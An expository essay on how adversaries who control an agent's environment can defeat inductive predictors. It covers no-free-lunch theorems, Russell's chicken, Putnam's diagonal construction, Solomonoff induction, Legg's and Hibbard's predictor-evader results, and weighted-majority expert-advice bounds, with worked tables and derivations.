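# Adversaries who control an agent's environment, and how well they must understand the agent

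## What an agent assumes about regularity, and how an adversary can break the assumption

An agent is anything that observes, predicts and acts, such as a program, an animal or a person. Its environment is everything that supplies its observations and responds to its actions. Often nobody controls the environment. The weather, for example, doesn't change in response to a forecast. But sometimes a person controls part or all of it. A farmer runs a henhouse, a spammer writes messages that a mail filter learns from, and the author of a web page decides what a program will find there. Someone with this control is an adversary if they want the agent to fail or to act as they wish.

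An agent that learns from experience has to assume that some patterns in its experience will continue. Whoever controls the environment can keep a pattern going until the agent relies on it, then break it. Philosophers of induction, learning theorists and security researchers have all worked on this problem since the 1960s, mostly without reading each other's work. They disagree about whether the adversary needs something close to a working copy of the agent's thinking or only a rough idea of how such agents behave, perhaps with some trial and error.

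### Why a learner has to assume something

Suppose a predictor has seen the bits 1, 1, 1 and must guess the next one. The patterns "always 1" and "three 1s, then three 0s" both fit what it has seen. The philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out in the 1950s that past data always contain several patterns that continue in incompatible ways, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) connect this point to machine learning in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*. A rule for predicting from data must therefore favour some continuations over others before any data arrive. This preference is the learner's inductive assumption, which machine-learning researchers call inductive bias.

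The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, describe what a predictor loses by having such a preference. The smallest version that Sterkenburg and Grünwald give covers three days, each recorded as 0 or 1, so there are eight possible sequences. A predictor needs a guess for each of seven possible records of the earlier days (the empty one, two of length one, four of length two), so there are 2⁷ = 128 possible predictors. Two of these, the repeater and the switcher, both guess 1 on the first day. After that, the repeater guesses the previous day's bit, and the switcher guesses the opposite bit.

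| Sequence | Repeater's errors | Switcher's errors |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | 0 | 2 |
| 110 | 1 | 1 |
| 101 | 2 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 011 | 2 | 2 |
| 010 | 3 | 1 |
| 001 | 2 | 2 |
| 000 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 12 of 24 | 12 of 24 |

Averaged over the eight possible three-day sequences, each of the 128 predictors gets half its guesses wrong. Anyone who knows the predictor and which of its guesses were wrong can reconstruct the sequence, so sequences and error patterns match one to one. Three guesses allow one pattern with no errors, three with one error, three with two, and one with three, so every predictor has exactly that mix of results across the eight sequences. The same argument works for any number of days.

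The average gives all eight sequences equal weight, which amounts to assuming that a fair coin produces the bits. Nobody can learn to predict a fair coin, but learning can work under other assumptions. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, point out that under the equal-weight assumption, a green sky tomorrow is as likely as a blue one even after a thousand years of blue skies. They propose giving more weight to problems with short descriptions, and prove that some algorithm then beats chance, though they call this particular result extremely weak.

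Wolpert disputes that the no-free-lunch result depends only on equal weights. In *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (2021), he argues that, loosely speaking, as many priors (weightings of the possible worlds adopted before seeing data) favour any algorithm A over a rival B as favour B over A. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that anyone who calls all algorithms equivalent must justify weighting the possible worlds equally, and that Wolpert has not done so. Their argument seems stronger, but an agent facing an adversary doesn't need to settle the dispute, because a weaker result holds without any weights. For every learner that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and a different learner does well.

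According to a summary of the theorems on AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, the sequences on which a good learner does worse may be fully random, or someone may have designed them to trick it. Doing worse on random sequences matters little, since no other learner would have predicted them reliably either.

### Indifferent and controlled environments

In the table, the repeater gets everything wrong on exactly one sequence, 010. Over twenty days it would again have exactly one such sequence, out of 1,048,576. A fair coin would land on it about once in a million runs. An adversary that knows the repeater's rule can produce it every time. (The philosopher Hilary Putnam built an argument about the limits of all predictors on sequences of this kind in 1963.)

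An agent can also do badly in an environment that no one controls. The repeater's worst sequence is plain alternation, which is common in nature. A repeater that looks outside only at noon and midnight will predict darkness at noon and daylight at midnight, and will be wrong every time until it changes its rule. If it begins to expect alternation, its errors will stop, because day and night go on alternating. An adversary can respond to the same change by holding the bit constant. Learning from past errors helps when the environment's surprises don't depend on the agent's guesses, because those errors are then a fair guide to future ones. An adversary can match the surprises to the guesses, and can keep doing so as the guesses change.

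The mathematician Norbert Wiener asked in 1950 whether the disorder that scientists struggle against is a Manichaean devil, which actively opposes order, or an Augustinian one, which is only the absence of order (quoted in *Norbert Wiener's Animal/Machine*). Learning theorists took up the active opponent as a mathematical device. *Online Learning via Sequential Complexities* (2010) drops the usual assumption that data come from some fixed distribution and treats them as moves in a game against a "malevolent intelligent nature". This is useful even when nobody believes such an opponent exists, because a guarantee that holds against the worst opponent also holds when the data come from an indifferent source, such as the weather.

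### The chicken and the farmer

Bertrand Russell (1912) gave the best-known example of an agent harmed by someone who controls its environment. In *The Problems of Philosophy*, he observed that domestic animals expect food when they see the person who usually feeds them, and that the man who has fed the chicken every day of its life finally wrings its neck.

Russell gave no numbers, but a rule of Pierre-Simon Laplace's supplies them. Suppose the chicken takes each day to have the same unknown probability p of bringing food, and starts out treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n feedings in n days, its probability of food on the next day is

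∫pⁿ⁺¹dp ÷ ∫pⁿdp = (n + 1)/(n + 2),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. On the first morning this gives 1/2. After 364 days it gives 365/366, or about 99.7%. If the farmer comes for the chicken on day 365, he comes on the morning when it has never been more confident.

The chicken does allow for days without food. By the same rule, the probability that the next m days all bring food is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), which is one half for n = 364 and m = 365. So on its last morning, the chicken gives even odds that at least one day in the coming year will bring no food. But its rule doesn't account for being killed on the day the food stops, or for a feeder who has a reason to stop. It fails because it assumes the days are interchangeable, so that nothing sets day 365 apart from day 12. The farmer treats those days differently because the chicken is worth eating only on the later one.

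The farmer needs to know only that the chicken extrapolates from past feedings. He doesn't need to know Laplace's rule or exactly how confident the chicken is. By that rule, it would be 99% sure of being fed again after 98 feedings and 99.9% sure after 998, but a chicken that learned half as fast, or by a quite different formula, would still walk up to him. He could misjudge by months how long it takes to trust him and still catch it. In Russell's telling, he doesn't set out to deceive the chicken. He feeds it to fatten it, and the trust it develops makes it easier to catch.

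Russell said that more refined views about the uniformity of nature would have been useful to the chicken, but it is hard to see how the chicken could have acquired them. A bird that had watched older birds vanish at about the same age might have inferred that it would vanish too, but the farmer decides which birds share a yard and so can keep it from seeing this pattern.

### What the adversary controls, and when it moves

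A farmer has most of the powers over a chicken that an adversary might have over an agent. He can control its observations by rattling an empty bucket, and its rewards by making grain plentiful near the coop and scarce by the fence. He can also change the rules that determine what its actions do, for example by latching a gate that opened with a push yesterday. If he raised the bird from the egg, he also chose the experience that formed its habits, which is the equivalent of a program's training data. Control over that experience lets an adversary create expectations in the agent instead of relying on those it already has. Most real adversaries control only part of the environment, so the agent still gets some observations that they did not arrange.

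Timing can matter more than knowledge of the agent. *Online Learning and Online Convex Optimization* (Shalev-Shwartz, 2011) describes an adversary that asks the same yes-or-no question every round, waits for the learner's answer, and then announces that the opposite was correct. The learner makes T mistakes in T rounds, whatever its strategy, even though the adversary knows nothing about it beyond its answers. Shalev-Shwartz credits this impossibility result to Thomas Cover. The result is one reason learning theorists score a learner by its regret, meaning how much worse it did than the best fixed strategy in some comparison set, instead of by its mistakes alone.

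Janken, a robot from the Ishikawa Watanabe Laboratory in Tokyo, wins every game of rock-paper-scissors it plays against people. According to The Robot Report's *This rock paper scissors robot has never lost to a human*, a high-speed camera detects the shape of the human hand within a millisecond as it starts to form, and the robot makes the shape that beats it. Because the robot reacts to the throw instead of predicting it, a player who chose by rolling dice would lose just as reliably.

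Shalev-Shwartz considers a weaker adversary, which gets no last-moment look and must fix the correct answer before the learner's coin lands. It may know the learner's whole strategy and every earlier toss, but not the current one. A learner that answers by tossing a fair coin is then wrong half the time on average, whatever answers the adversary chooses. Such a learner is a randomised agent, meaning that its choices depend partly on random bits that the adversary is assumed not to know. Theorists also distinguish two kinds of adversary that move first. An oblivious adversary fixes all its moves before play begins, like someone who sets a printed exam. An adaptive adversary chooses each move in light of what the agent has done so far, like an examiner who picks the next question after hearing the last answer.

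### What the adversary may know

An adversary that has to move before it sees the agent's choice must predict that choice, or do without predicting it. Anything it uses to predict the agent is a model of the agent, from a rule of thumb upwards. A simulation is a more demanding thing, a model that reproduces the agent's own computation step by step. Between full knowledge and very little, an adversary may have:

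- an exact simulation of the agent, including its random bits;
- the agent's algorithm, but not the random bits;
- a model learned from watching how the agent behaves;
- feedback from trials, which tells it only whether each attempt worked;
- general knowledge of similar agents, and nothing about this one.

An adversary that knows the agent's random bits has the same advantage as Janken, even if it moves first. In *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) imagines copying a random string from a quantum device and giving one copy to the learner and the other to its opponent. Randomness then no longer protects the learner, although its choices are exactly as random as before.

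An adversary who knows an agent's algorithm but not its random bits knows only the probability of each move. In rock-paper-scissors, those probabilities are no help against a player who throws each option a third of the time. But if the player throws rock half the time and splits the rest evenly, always playing paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. An adversary could learn these probabilities by watching the player, without seeing the algorithm. People are especially vulnerable because they are bad at acting randomly. A commenter on the essay *Paranoia* notes that someone who does whatever feels random is following fixed ideas about what randomness looks like, and that a smarter opponent may come to predict that person better than the person can.

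An adversary can use trial and error without a theory of the agent, but it needs repeated chances, outcomes it can see, and an agent that does not grow wary. General knowledge is even easier to get, since the adversary can gather it entirely from other agents. Security researchers call it transfer when an attack developed on one system succeeds against another that the attacker has never studied. They call an attack white-box if the attacker can read the agent's internals, and black-box if the attacker sees only inputs and outputs.

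The list is not quite a ranking. A perfect copy of last month's program may be worth less than ten trials against today's.

### The dispute, and three different aims

The case for needing a detailed model rests on agents that think and keep learning. *Modelling Deception*, an essay on how one agent might mislead another, imagines Bob playing poker against Alice. Bob can use a simple heuristic, such as acting confident because Alice tends to read confidence as a good hand, or planting a false tell like rubbing his elbows. He can also use a more complicated heuristic, or run a mental model of Alice to see roughly how she would react. According to the essay, running a model seems necessary when the two interact for a long time and Alice has other sources of information. That is plausible, since even a bluff that works gives Alice evidence about bluffs. But the model only has to be a fair approximation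 of Alice, which is much less than a copy.

The farmer and the chess computer, by contrast, can succeed without modeling how their opponents think. Latent Space's *Adversarial Reasoning* observes that in games where both players see everything, a program can calculate the best move by assuming that the opponent will also play well. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the leading human Go players, relied on skill at the game and did not have to model human thought. Latent Space limits this point to games without hidden information. It argues that when players hold secrets, as in poker, they have to manage each other's beliefs.

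Part of the disagreement comes from running together three things that an adversary might want, which may call for very different knowledge.

The most demanding aim for an adversary that moves first is to make every prediction wrong. Against a predictor without random bits, only one of the 2ᵀ possible sequences achieves this over T rounds. Writing that sequence down in advance amounts to knowing all T guesses, so a single mistake about the agent is enough to make the adversary fail. Against an agent that guesses by tossing a fair coin, the adversary can succeed only by luck.

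An adversary might want only one serious failure. Then the farmer's ignorance doesn't hurt him, because almost any morning after the first few weeks would work. Randomness also protects the agent much less. Suppose the chicken tosses a fair coin each day to decide whether to come when called. The farmer can't predict the coin, but he can wait with the axe every morning. The chicken survives k mornings with probability (1/2)ᵏ, which is less than one in a thousand after ten mornings.

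An adversary might instead want to steer the agent to a particular action. Ruling out one option is enough if the agent has only two, but an agent with a hundred options can go wrong in ninety-nine ways that don't help the adversary. Steering therefore takes some knowledge of which experiences lead to which actions. How much it takes depends on the agent and the action. A trail of grain will bring a chicken into a coop, while getting a cautious investor to sign a particular contract may take months of study. Steering can also involve making the agent's predictions come true rather than fail. A farmer who wants the chicken in the coop by nightfall puts grain there every evening, as the chicken has learned to expect.

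## Sequences built to defeat a known predictor, from 1963

Anyone who knows the repeater's rule can write down the one sequence on which it is always wrong. Hilary Putnam found a way to do this to any predictor that a computer can run. His target was Rudolf Carnap, who hoped to define a "degree of confirmation", a number for how strongly evidence supports a prediction. In *'Degree of confirmation' and inductive logic*, Putnam (1963) argued that no such definition could be adequate.

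*Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2018) presents the argument as a conflict between two requirements. A universal learning machine should eventually learn every computable pattern, meaning every sequence of bits that some program could print. It should also be computable, since otherwise nobody could use it. Putnam proved that no machine meets both requirements.

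### Running the predictor and writing the other bit

An adversary can build a sequence in three steps against any program that reads the bits so far and gives a probability that the next bit is 1.

1. Run the program on the empty record. If it gives 1 a probability above one half, write 0. Otherwise write 1.
2. Run the program on the record so far, including the bit just written, and choose the next bit by the same rule.
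3. Repeat step 2 forever.

The program never assigns a probability above one half to the bit that comes next, so it never converges on the right predictions. Yet the sequence is computable, because the three steps form a program, and another predictor could get every bit right by carrying out the same steps. In the no-free-lunch theorems, by contrast, failures on sequences with no pattern to learn also count.

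Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument, after Georg Cantor's proof that no list contains every infinite sequence of bits. Flipping the first bit of the first sequence on a list, the second bit of the second, and so on down the diagonal produces a sequence that differs from every one on the list.

Laplace's rule, which set the chicken's confidence, is a simple test case. After n bits, k of them 1s, it gives a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) that the next bit is 1.

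| Bits so far | Probability of 1 | Bit the adversary writes | Probability that bit had |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 101 | 3/5 | 0 | 2/5 |
| 1010 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 10101 | 4/7 | 0 | 3/7 |

The resulting sequence alternates between 0 and 1. The pattern is easy to spot within ten bits, but a rule that only counts 1s will keep estimating the probability of a 1 at about one half, however long the sequence runs.

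A better predictor might count separately what has followed a 1 and what has followed a 0. It learns alternation quickly, but against it the three steps produce 1, 1, 0 and then 1, 1, 0, 0 over and over. A predictor that looks back two bits learns that sequence, but a different sequence defeats it. Putnam's argument shows that every improved predictor can be defeated this way, as long as it is still a program that always gives an answer.

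At every step, the adversary has to know which bit the predictor rates as more likely given the exact record so far. The construction finds this out by running the predictor, but any program whose predictions always fall on the same side of one half as the predictor's would also work. An adversary that could see each prediction before choosing the bit, like the one in Cover's impossibility result, would write the same sequence without running any program.

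### Letting the pattern run, then breaking it

Putnam's original construction was closer to what the farmer does. It adds 1s to the sequence until the predictor assigns a probability above one half to the next digit being 1, then adds a 0, and repeats these steps indefinitely. The predictor can never converge on this sequence either.

An adversary that wants more confident errors can wait until the predictor's confidence passes a higher threshold. Against Laplace's rule, a threshold of 90% produces nine 1s and a 0, repeated forever. The predictor is more than 90% sure of a 1 every time a 0 arrives, but it is wrong only one time in ten. On the alternating sequence, it did badly at every step but was never more than two-thirds confident.

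This version requires the adversary to know less about the predictor. As Sterkenburg states Putnam's condition, the adversary must be able to compute some point, not necessarily the first, at which the predictor expects the pattern to continue. An adversary that wrote nineteen 1s before each 0, out of caution or ignorance, would still defeat Laplace's rule every time, because the rule would predict another 1 with about 95% confidence just before each 0.

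Carnap replied that Putnam was asking for too much. One of Putnam's examples was a law that makes exactly the prime-numbered positions in a series red, and Carnap said no physicist would seriously consider such a law. He wanted inductive logic to cover only laws in which each outcome depends on a fixed number of outcomes just before it. That restriction is sensible if nature supplies the data, but it doesn't help against an adversary, who could easily put red counters at the prime positions. A predictor that learned every law of Carnap's kind would still fail on some sequence that follows another kind of law.

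Putnam thought that working scientists escape his argument because they invent theories, and found it incredible that "Science could in principle be done by a moron (or an electronic computer)". His model scientist uses the earliest proposed hypothesis that still fits the data. This method learns any computable pattern that someone eventually proposes. But Sterkenburg, building on work by the philosopher Kevin Kelly and colleagues, points out that the hypotheses must have a source. If a program generates them, then the program and the method together make a computable predictor, which the three steps defeat. If they come from a source that the adversary cannot compute, the scientist is safe from this construction, but for much the same reason as an agent with secret random bits.

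### Solomonoff's mixture and why nobody can run it

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a predictor that does learn every computable pattern. It treats every program as a possible source of the data and averages their predictions. Write μᵢ(x) for the probability that program i gives to a sequence x, and wᵢ for the weight of that program, where the weights are positive and add up to at most 1. The mixture gives x the probability

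ξ(x) = Σ wᵢ μᵢ(x),

and after seeing x it predicts a 1 with probability ξ(x1)/ξ(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1. Programs that predict badly lose influence. Shorter programs usually start with more weight.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, bounds how badly such a mixture can do. A predictor gets one penalty point when it gave probability 1/2 to the bit that occurred, two points for 1/4, and in general −log₂ of the probability. On any sequence, the mixture's total penalty exceeds that of program i by at most −log₂ wᵢ, where wᵢ is the program's weight in the mixture. If an adversary's sequence comes from a program with weight 1/1,024, that program predicts the sequence perfectly and gets no penalty, so the mixture gets at most ten points over the whole infinite sequence. The mixture can therefore give the bit that occurs a probability of 1/2 or less at most ten times.

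Putnam's three steps do not work against this predictor because nobody can carry out step 1. A mixture over all computable predictors requires a list of exactly the programs that always produce an answer, and no program can generate that list. Solomonoff therefore also admitted programs that may get stuck partway, as did Leonid Levin, who later made the idea rigorous. Nobody can compute the resulting probabilities exactly, but a computer can produce estimates that only rise towards them. The mixture over this wider class belongs to the class, so it looked like a method in its own right that does about as well as any possible method.

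Sterkenburg's objection is that a prediction is a ratio, ξ(x1)/ξ(x). Rising estimates of the top and the bottom do not give rising estimates of the ratio, which may go up or down as they improve. He proves with Putnam's original construction that no program can produce rising estimates of the predictions:

- Suppose some program could. Write 1s and keep running the program until an estimate for another 1 passes one half. This must happen, because the mixture learns the sequence of all 1s.
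- The true probability is at least as high as the estimate, so the mixture expects a 1. Write a 0 and start again.
- The result is a computable sequence on which the mixture never settles. But the mixture settles on every computable sequence, so the supposed program cannot exist.

Only estimates that eventually converge remain, and nobody can know how close they have come. If predictors of this weaker kind also count as methods, the three steps work against them too, provided the adversary has a source of answers to the halting problem (whether a given program ever stops). The same happens at every higher level of uncomputability that Sterkenburg considers, and he concludes that there can be no universal prediction method.

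This does not give an ordinary adversary a sequence that beats the ideal mixture, since no computable sequence does. It matters more for agents that only approximate the ideal. Someone using the mixture has to stop the estimates at some point and act on them. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the user has a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. Sterkenburg adds that any computable predictor counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's, given a suitable choice of the machine that defines the weights. Knowing that an agent approximates Solomonoff induction therefore says little about which sequences will fool it. (The full mixture also gives weight to programs that contain reasoners with an interest in its predictions, which became a separate worry in the 2010s.)

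### How complex the bad sequence has to be

Shane Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) asks how much more complex than a predictor a sequence must be to defeat it. Legg measures the complexity of each by the length of its shortest program, and considers predictors that name the next bit instead of giving a probability. He proves that for each such predictor there is a sequence that makes it wrong at every step, and that the shortest program for this sequence is longer than the predictor's by at most a fixed number of bits. The extra bits hold the instructions to run the predictor and flip its answer. Flipping a bit takes almost no time or memory, so the result also holds if one measures complexity by time or memory instead.

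A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have complexity of about n or more. If it were much simpler, the sequence built to defeat it would be among those it is supposed to learn. Legg also shows that such predictors exist with complexity of about n. His example contains the number h, the count of programs of length n or less that print forever. The predictor runs all programs up to that length in parallel until h of them have printed enough bits, then predicts the next bit using one whose output matches the sequence so far. Because it has h, it doesn't need to work out which programs will get stuck.

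Simple predictors can still learn some very complex sequences. For example, one that always guesses 0 will eventually be right about a sequence of a million random bits followed by endless 0s. But no simple predictor can learn every sequence up to a high level of complexity. Legg also proves that in any given formal system, beyond some value of n, nobody can prove that a particular predictor, however complex, learns all sequences of complexity up to n. He puts the threshold at around 1,000 for reasonable choices of system.

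Legg's most useful result for an agent facing an adversary is that a single short program can learn every sequence whose nth bit, at least from some point on, takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute. After seeing n bits, the program runs every program of length n or less for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps, keeps those whose output matches the bits seen so far, and copies the next bit from the first of them in a fixed order. Predicting the twenty-first bit this way takes up to about 4.4 trillion steps. A sequence that keeps defeating this predictor must therefore take an enormous amount of computation to produce. An adversary with enough computing power to run the predictor can produce such a sequence, but one with much less can't.

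### Hibbard's game between predictors and evaders

Bill Hibbard's *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* (2008) turned this into a game between two programs, a predictor and an evader. In each round, both choose a bit without seeing the other's current move, but they can remember all earlier moves. The predictor wins the round if the bits match; otherwise the evader does. Legg's sequences correspond to evaders that ignore what the predictor does. The roles are symmetrical, since flipping the output of a good predictor turns it into a good evader.

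Hibbard proves that for any computable limit on running time, some predictor eventually wins every round against every evader within that limit, and some evader does the same against every predictor within it. The winning program uses Legg's method, running all possible opponents up to a growing length, dropping those that disagree with the record, and choosing its moves based on the first that remains. Hibbard calls the game a computational resources arms race, in which a side with enough of an advantage to simulate all possible opponents can always win.

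The winner's only initial information about its opponent is a limit on the opponent's running time. It gets everything else from the opponent's moves, so this is a black-box attack. It can settle on any program that keeps making the same moves as the opponent, even if that program is not the opponent's own.

The winner can lose a round for each wrong candidate ahead of the right one, and there may be around 10³⁰ of these for an opponent whose program is 100 bits long. Hibbard cites an estimate that the universe has performed at most 10¹²⁰ elementary operations, and a limit of 2ⁿ steps exceeds that number after 400 rounds. A predictor built for that limit could learn any sequence that the universe can generate, but running it would take more computation than the universe can perform.

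To see whether the arms race also occurs on a small scale, Hibbard wrote players that used lookup tables to learn their opponent's behaviour. The size of a player's table represented its computing resources, and it grew when the player won a round and shrank when it lost. He added occasional random moves so that repeated runs would vary. Over a broad range of settings, one player eventually took all the resources and kept them. When random moves were more frequent, neither player could keep everything.

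The runaway is partly due to the rule that winners get bigger tables, so it is weak evidence about contests in which resources don't depend on the score. The experiments do suggest that a bigger table helps, even though neither player simulates the other. A lookup table can store an opponent's moves in earlier situations without storing any of the procedure that produced them.

Hibbard later made the game into a measure of intelligence that scores a predictor by how far it gets through a hierarchy of increasingly difficult sets of evaders. *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (2021) extends this measure.

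### Cheaper adversaries and stronger agents

Putnam and Legg show that running the predictor exactly is enough to defeat it completely, but not that an adversary has to do so. Legg's bound on the complexity of the bad sequence is an upper limit, and the actual complexity can be far lower. For example, the bad sequence for Laplace's rule is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, which someone could write without calculating any probabilities, knowing only that the predictor counts 1s. One fixed sequence can even defeat a whole class of predictors. *Universal Relationships in Measures of Unpredictability* (2009) gives the example of the binary digits of π. A program that computes π predicts them perfectly, but any predictor with a fixed amount of memory keeps making errors, even if whoever supplies the digits knows nothing about the predictor.

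An adversary can also cause frequent errors with an imperfect model of the agent, and needs an exact one only to guarantee an error at every step. Suppose the adversary predicts the agent's next guess correctly 90% of the time, independently at each step. Over 100 steps the agent will make about 90 errors, but the chance of an error at every step is about 1 in 38,000.

Partial control of the data can also be enough. Belot's *Mechanical Turkeys* studies a game in which two players take turns extending one sequence by as many bits as they like. If the predictor always gives an answer, a player who can run it can always use a turn to bring its overall success rate below one third, whatever the other player adds. After 1,000 correct guesses, this takes just over 2,000 bits. With the 90% model, it would take about 2,900.

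The simplest evader tosses a fair coin, which, as Hibbard notes, wins half the rounds against any predictor. An adversary that models the agent, however, can make it fail where another predictor would have succeeded.

An adversary with much less computing power than the agent can't run it in time to carry out Putnam's three steps. Rough models of the agent lose their value too, because the agent can learn how the adversary uses them. Suppose the agent can run every program the adversary might be using, and predicts with a mixture like Solomonoff's that weights each program of length L by 2⁻ᴸ. The bound on the mixture's errors still holds, so an adversary with a 1,000-bit program and no random bits can make the agent assign a probability of one half or less to the actual next bit at most 1,000 times.

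A limit on the number of errors doesn't limit how serious each one is, and a weak adversary can still cause some very confident errors. It can rely on any good learner to expect another 1 after a thousand 1s in a row. If it chooses at random when to break the pattern, the agent can learn how often breaks come but not when the next one will come. With a break every thousand steps on average, even the best possible predictor will be about 99.9% sure of a 1 each time a 0 arrives.

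An agent can also escape simulation by sometimes failing to answer. Belot describes a 1975 predictor by Karlis Podnieks that searches a slowly growing list of programs for one that reproduces the bits so far and gives a next bit. If there is no such program on the list, it searches forever. On a sequence that the Nth program computes, it fails at most 2ᴺ + log₂ n times in the first n steps, counting wrong and missing answers. For N = 10 and a million steps, that is at most about 1,044 failures, or 0.1%. An adversary that runs this predictor to build a sequence may wait forever for the answer it needs to write the next bit. The predictor can still make infinitely many errors on some computable sequences, though ever more rarely. And since nobody can tell in general whether its search will end, an agent that has to act by a deadline can't rely on it.

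## Guarantees against an opponent who chooses the data, from 1989

An agent that must always give an answer cannot learn every computable pattern, and an adversary that can run the agent can make every answer wrong. Learning theorists responded by proving that, whatever the data, an agent would make few more errors than the best of a given set of advisers, rather than trying to keep its errors low in absolute terms.

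Blum's *On-Line Algorithms in Machine Learning* introduces the idea with a forecaster who predicts each day whether it will rain. Each morning n experts answer yes or no, the forecaster chooses an answer, and by evening everyone knows whether it rained. An expert can be a person, a program or a fixed rule such as "always yes". The theory doesn't assume that the experts are competent or independent, or that the weather follows any pattern. Past performance therefore can't be assumed to predict future results, as Blum and Sharma (2025) note in *Online learning*.

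The statistician James Hannan proved a guarantee of this kind in 1957, for games that two players repeat many times. His strategy counts how often the opponent has made each move and plays a smoothed version of the best response to those counts. The smoothing matters because a player who always makes the exact best response is predictable, and in a game like matching pennies a predictable player can lose every round. According to *A Conversation with James Hannan* (Gilliland and Ramamoorthi, 2010), computer scientists rediscovered his results in the 1990s, perhaps because his cryptic style and notation had obscured them.

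### Voting with weights

Suppose first that one of the n experts is never wrong. The learner can take a majority vote among the experts that have made no mistakes so far. Each wrong vote removes at least half of those experts, so the learner makes at most log₂ n mistakes, or four with 16 experts. But if no expert is perfect, this method eventually removes all of them.

Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth solved this problem in 1989 by reducing an expert's influence instead of removing it. Their paper, *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, is the one from which Yudkowsky's essay takes its title. In Blum's version, the algorithm has three steps:

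1. Give every expert a weight of 1.
2. Predict the answer that has more total weight behind it.
3. When the correct answer arrives, halve the weight of every expert that was wrong, and return to step 2.

Let m be the number of mistakes the best expert makes, and M the number the learner makes. The total weight starts at n. When the learner is wrong, at least half the total weight was behind the wrong answer, and halving that part removes at least a quarter of the total. After M mistakes, the total is therefore at most n(3/4)ᴹ. The best expert alone still has a weight of (1/2)ᵐ, and the total can't be smaller than that, so

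(1/2)ᵐ ≤ n(3/4)ᴹ.

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

M ≤ (m + log₂ n)/log₂(4/3) ≈ 2.41(m + log₂ n).

If there are 16 experts and the best one makes ten mistakes, the bound is about 33.7 mistakes, no matter how long the sequence is. Doubling the number of experts raises the bound by only 2.41.

A randomised version keeps the same weights, but in each round it picks one expert at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and copies that expert's answer. Write Fₜ for the share of the weight behind the wrong answer in round t. This is also the learner's chance of a mistake in that round, so its expected number of mistakes M is the sum of all the Fₜ. Halving the weights of the wrong experts multiplies the total by 1 − Fₜ/2, which gives

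(1/2)ᵐ ≤ n(1 − F₁/2)(1 − F₂/2)(1 − F₃/2)…

Since ln(1 − x) is never more than −x, taking natural logarithms gives −m ln 2 ≤ ln n − M/2, and so

M ≤ 2m ln 2 + 2 ln n ≈ 1.39m + 2 ln n.

In the same example, this is about 19.4. Blum explains that randomising "dilutes the worst case". The worst case for the deterministic learner is a round in which slightly more than half the weight is wrong, because it is then certain to make a mistake and removes only a quarter of the weight. The randomised learner has only about an even chance of making a mistake in that round.

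A gentler penalty brings the learner closer to the best expert in the long run. Multiplying by 3/4 instead of 1/2 changes the randomised bound to 1.15m + 4 ln n. With 16 experts, the new bound is lower if the best expert makes at least 24 mistakes. By adjusting the penalty as it goes, a randomised learner can bring the multiple of m arbitrarily close to 1, while for a deterministic learner the multiple approaches 2. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice* (2023) proved that the best possible randomised bound is half the deterministic one, which settled a question that had been open for about 30 years.

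### Two experts and a predictable learner

No deterministic learner can guarantee making fewer than twice as many mistakes as the best expert. Suppose one expert always answers 0 and the other always answers 1. An adversary that can predict the learner, like Cover's, can make it wrong in all T rounds. Exactly one expert is right in each round, so the better of the two is wrong at most T/2 times.

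Against weighted majority with halving, if ties go to 1, the adversary's sequence is 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on:

| Round | Weight of "always 0" | Weight of "always 1" | Learner predicts | Correct bit | Randomised learner's chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |

After 100 rounds, the deterministic learner has made 100 mistakes and each expert has made 50. On the same sequence, the randomised learner makes about 58 mistakes on average.

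The adversary has to know how the learner breaks ties. If it guesses wrong and starts with a 1, the learner is wrong only in every second round of the alternating sequence and makes 50 mistakes, no more than either expert. But an adversary that sees the learner's first answer can correct its guess and make the learner wrong in every later round.

The upper bound limits even a perfectly informed adversary. To make a weighted majority learner with 16 experts wrong 100 times in a row, the adversary has to make every expert wrong at least 38 times. Littlestone and Warmuth also give a version for an infinite list of experts, which adds experts as mistakes accumulate. That version is a program that always answers, so Putnam's three steps can make it wrong every time, but only with a sequence on which every expert is wrong at least 41% of the time in the long run.

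### What the adversary may know

The deterministic bound holds against any adversary. The adversary may know the algorithm, the weights and the experts' advice, and may even choose that advice. It may also hear the learner's prediction before deciding which answer is correct. Unlike in Hibbard's arms race, an adversary with far more computing power than the learner still can't force more mistakes than the bound allows.

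For the randomised bound, Littlestone and Warmuth assume only that the data in each round do not depend on the learner's random choice in that round, so the adversary may know everything else. (What the gain from randomising means in practice has been in dispute since 2008.)

Littlestone and Warmuth point out that the learner could draw one random number r between 0 and 1 at the start and reuse it in every round, answering 1 whenever the share of the weight behind 1 is at least r. The bound on expected mistakes still holds if the adversary is oblivious. But an adaptive adversary could calculate that share, learn from each answer whether r is above or below it, and narrow r down until it can predict most answers. The learner can prevent this by drawing a new random number in each round.

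An unlucky learner can also make more mistakes than the bound on the expected number. To bound the chance of this, Littlestone and Warmuth assume that the learner uses fresh random numbers and that the data do not depend on its answers. If b is a bound on the expected number of mistakes, the chance of more than (1 + a)b mistakes is then at most exp(−a²b/3), for any a from 0 to 1. In the example with 16 experts, where b is 19.4, the learner has less than a 0.2% chance of making more than twice that many mistakes.

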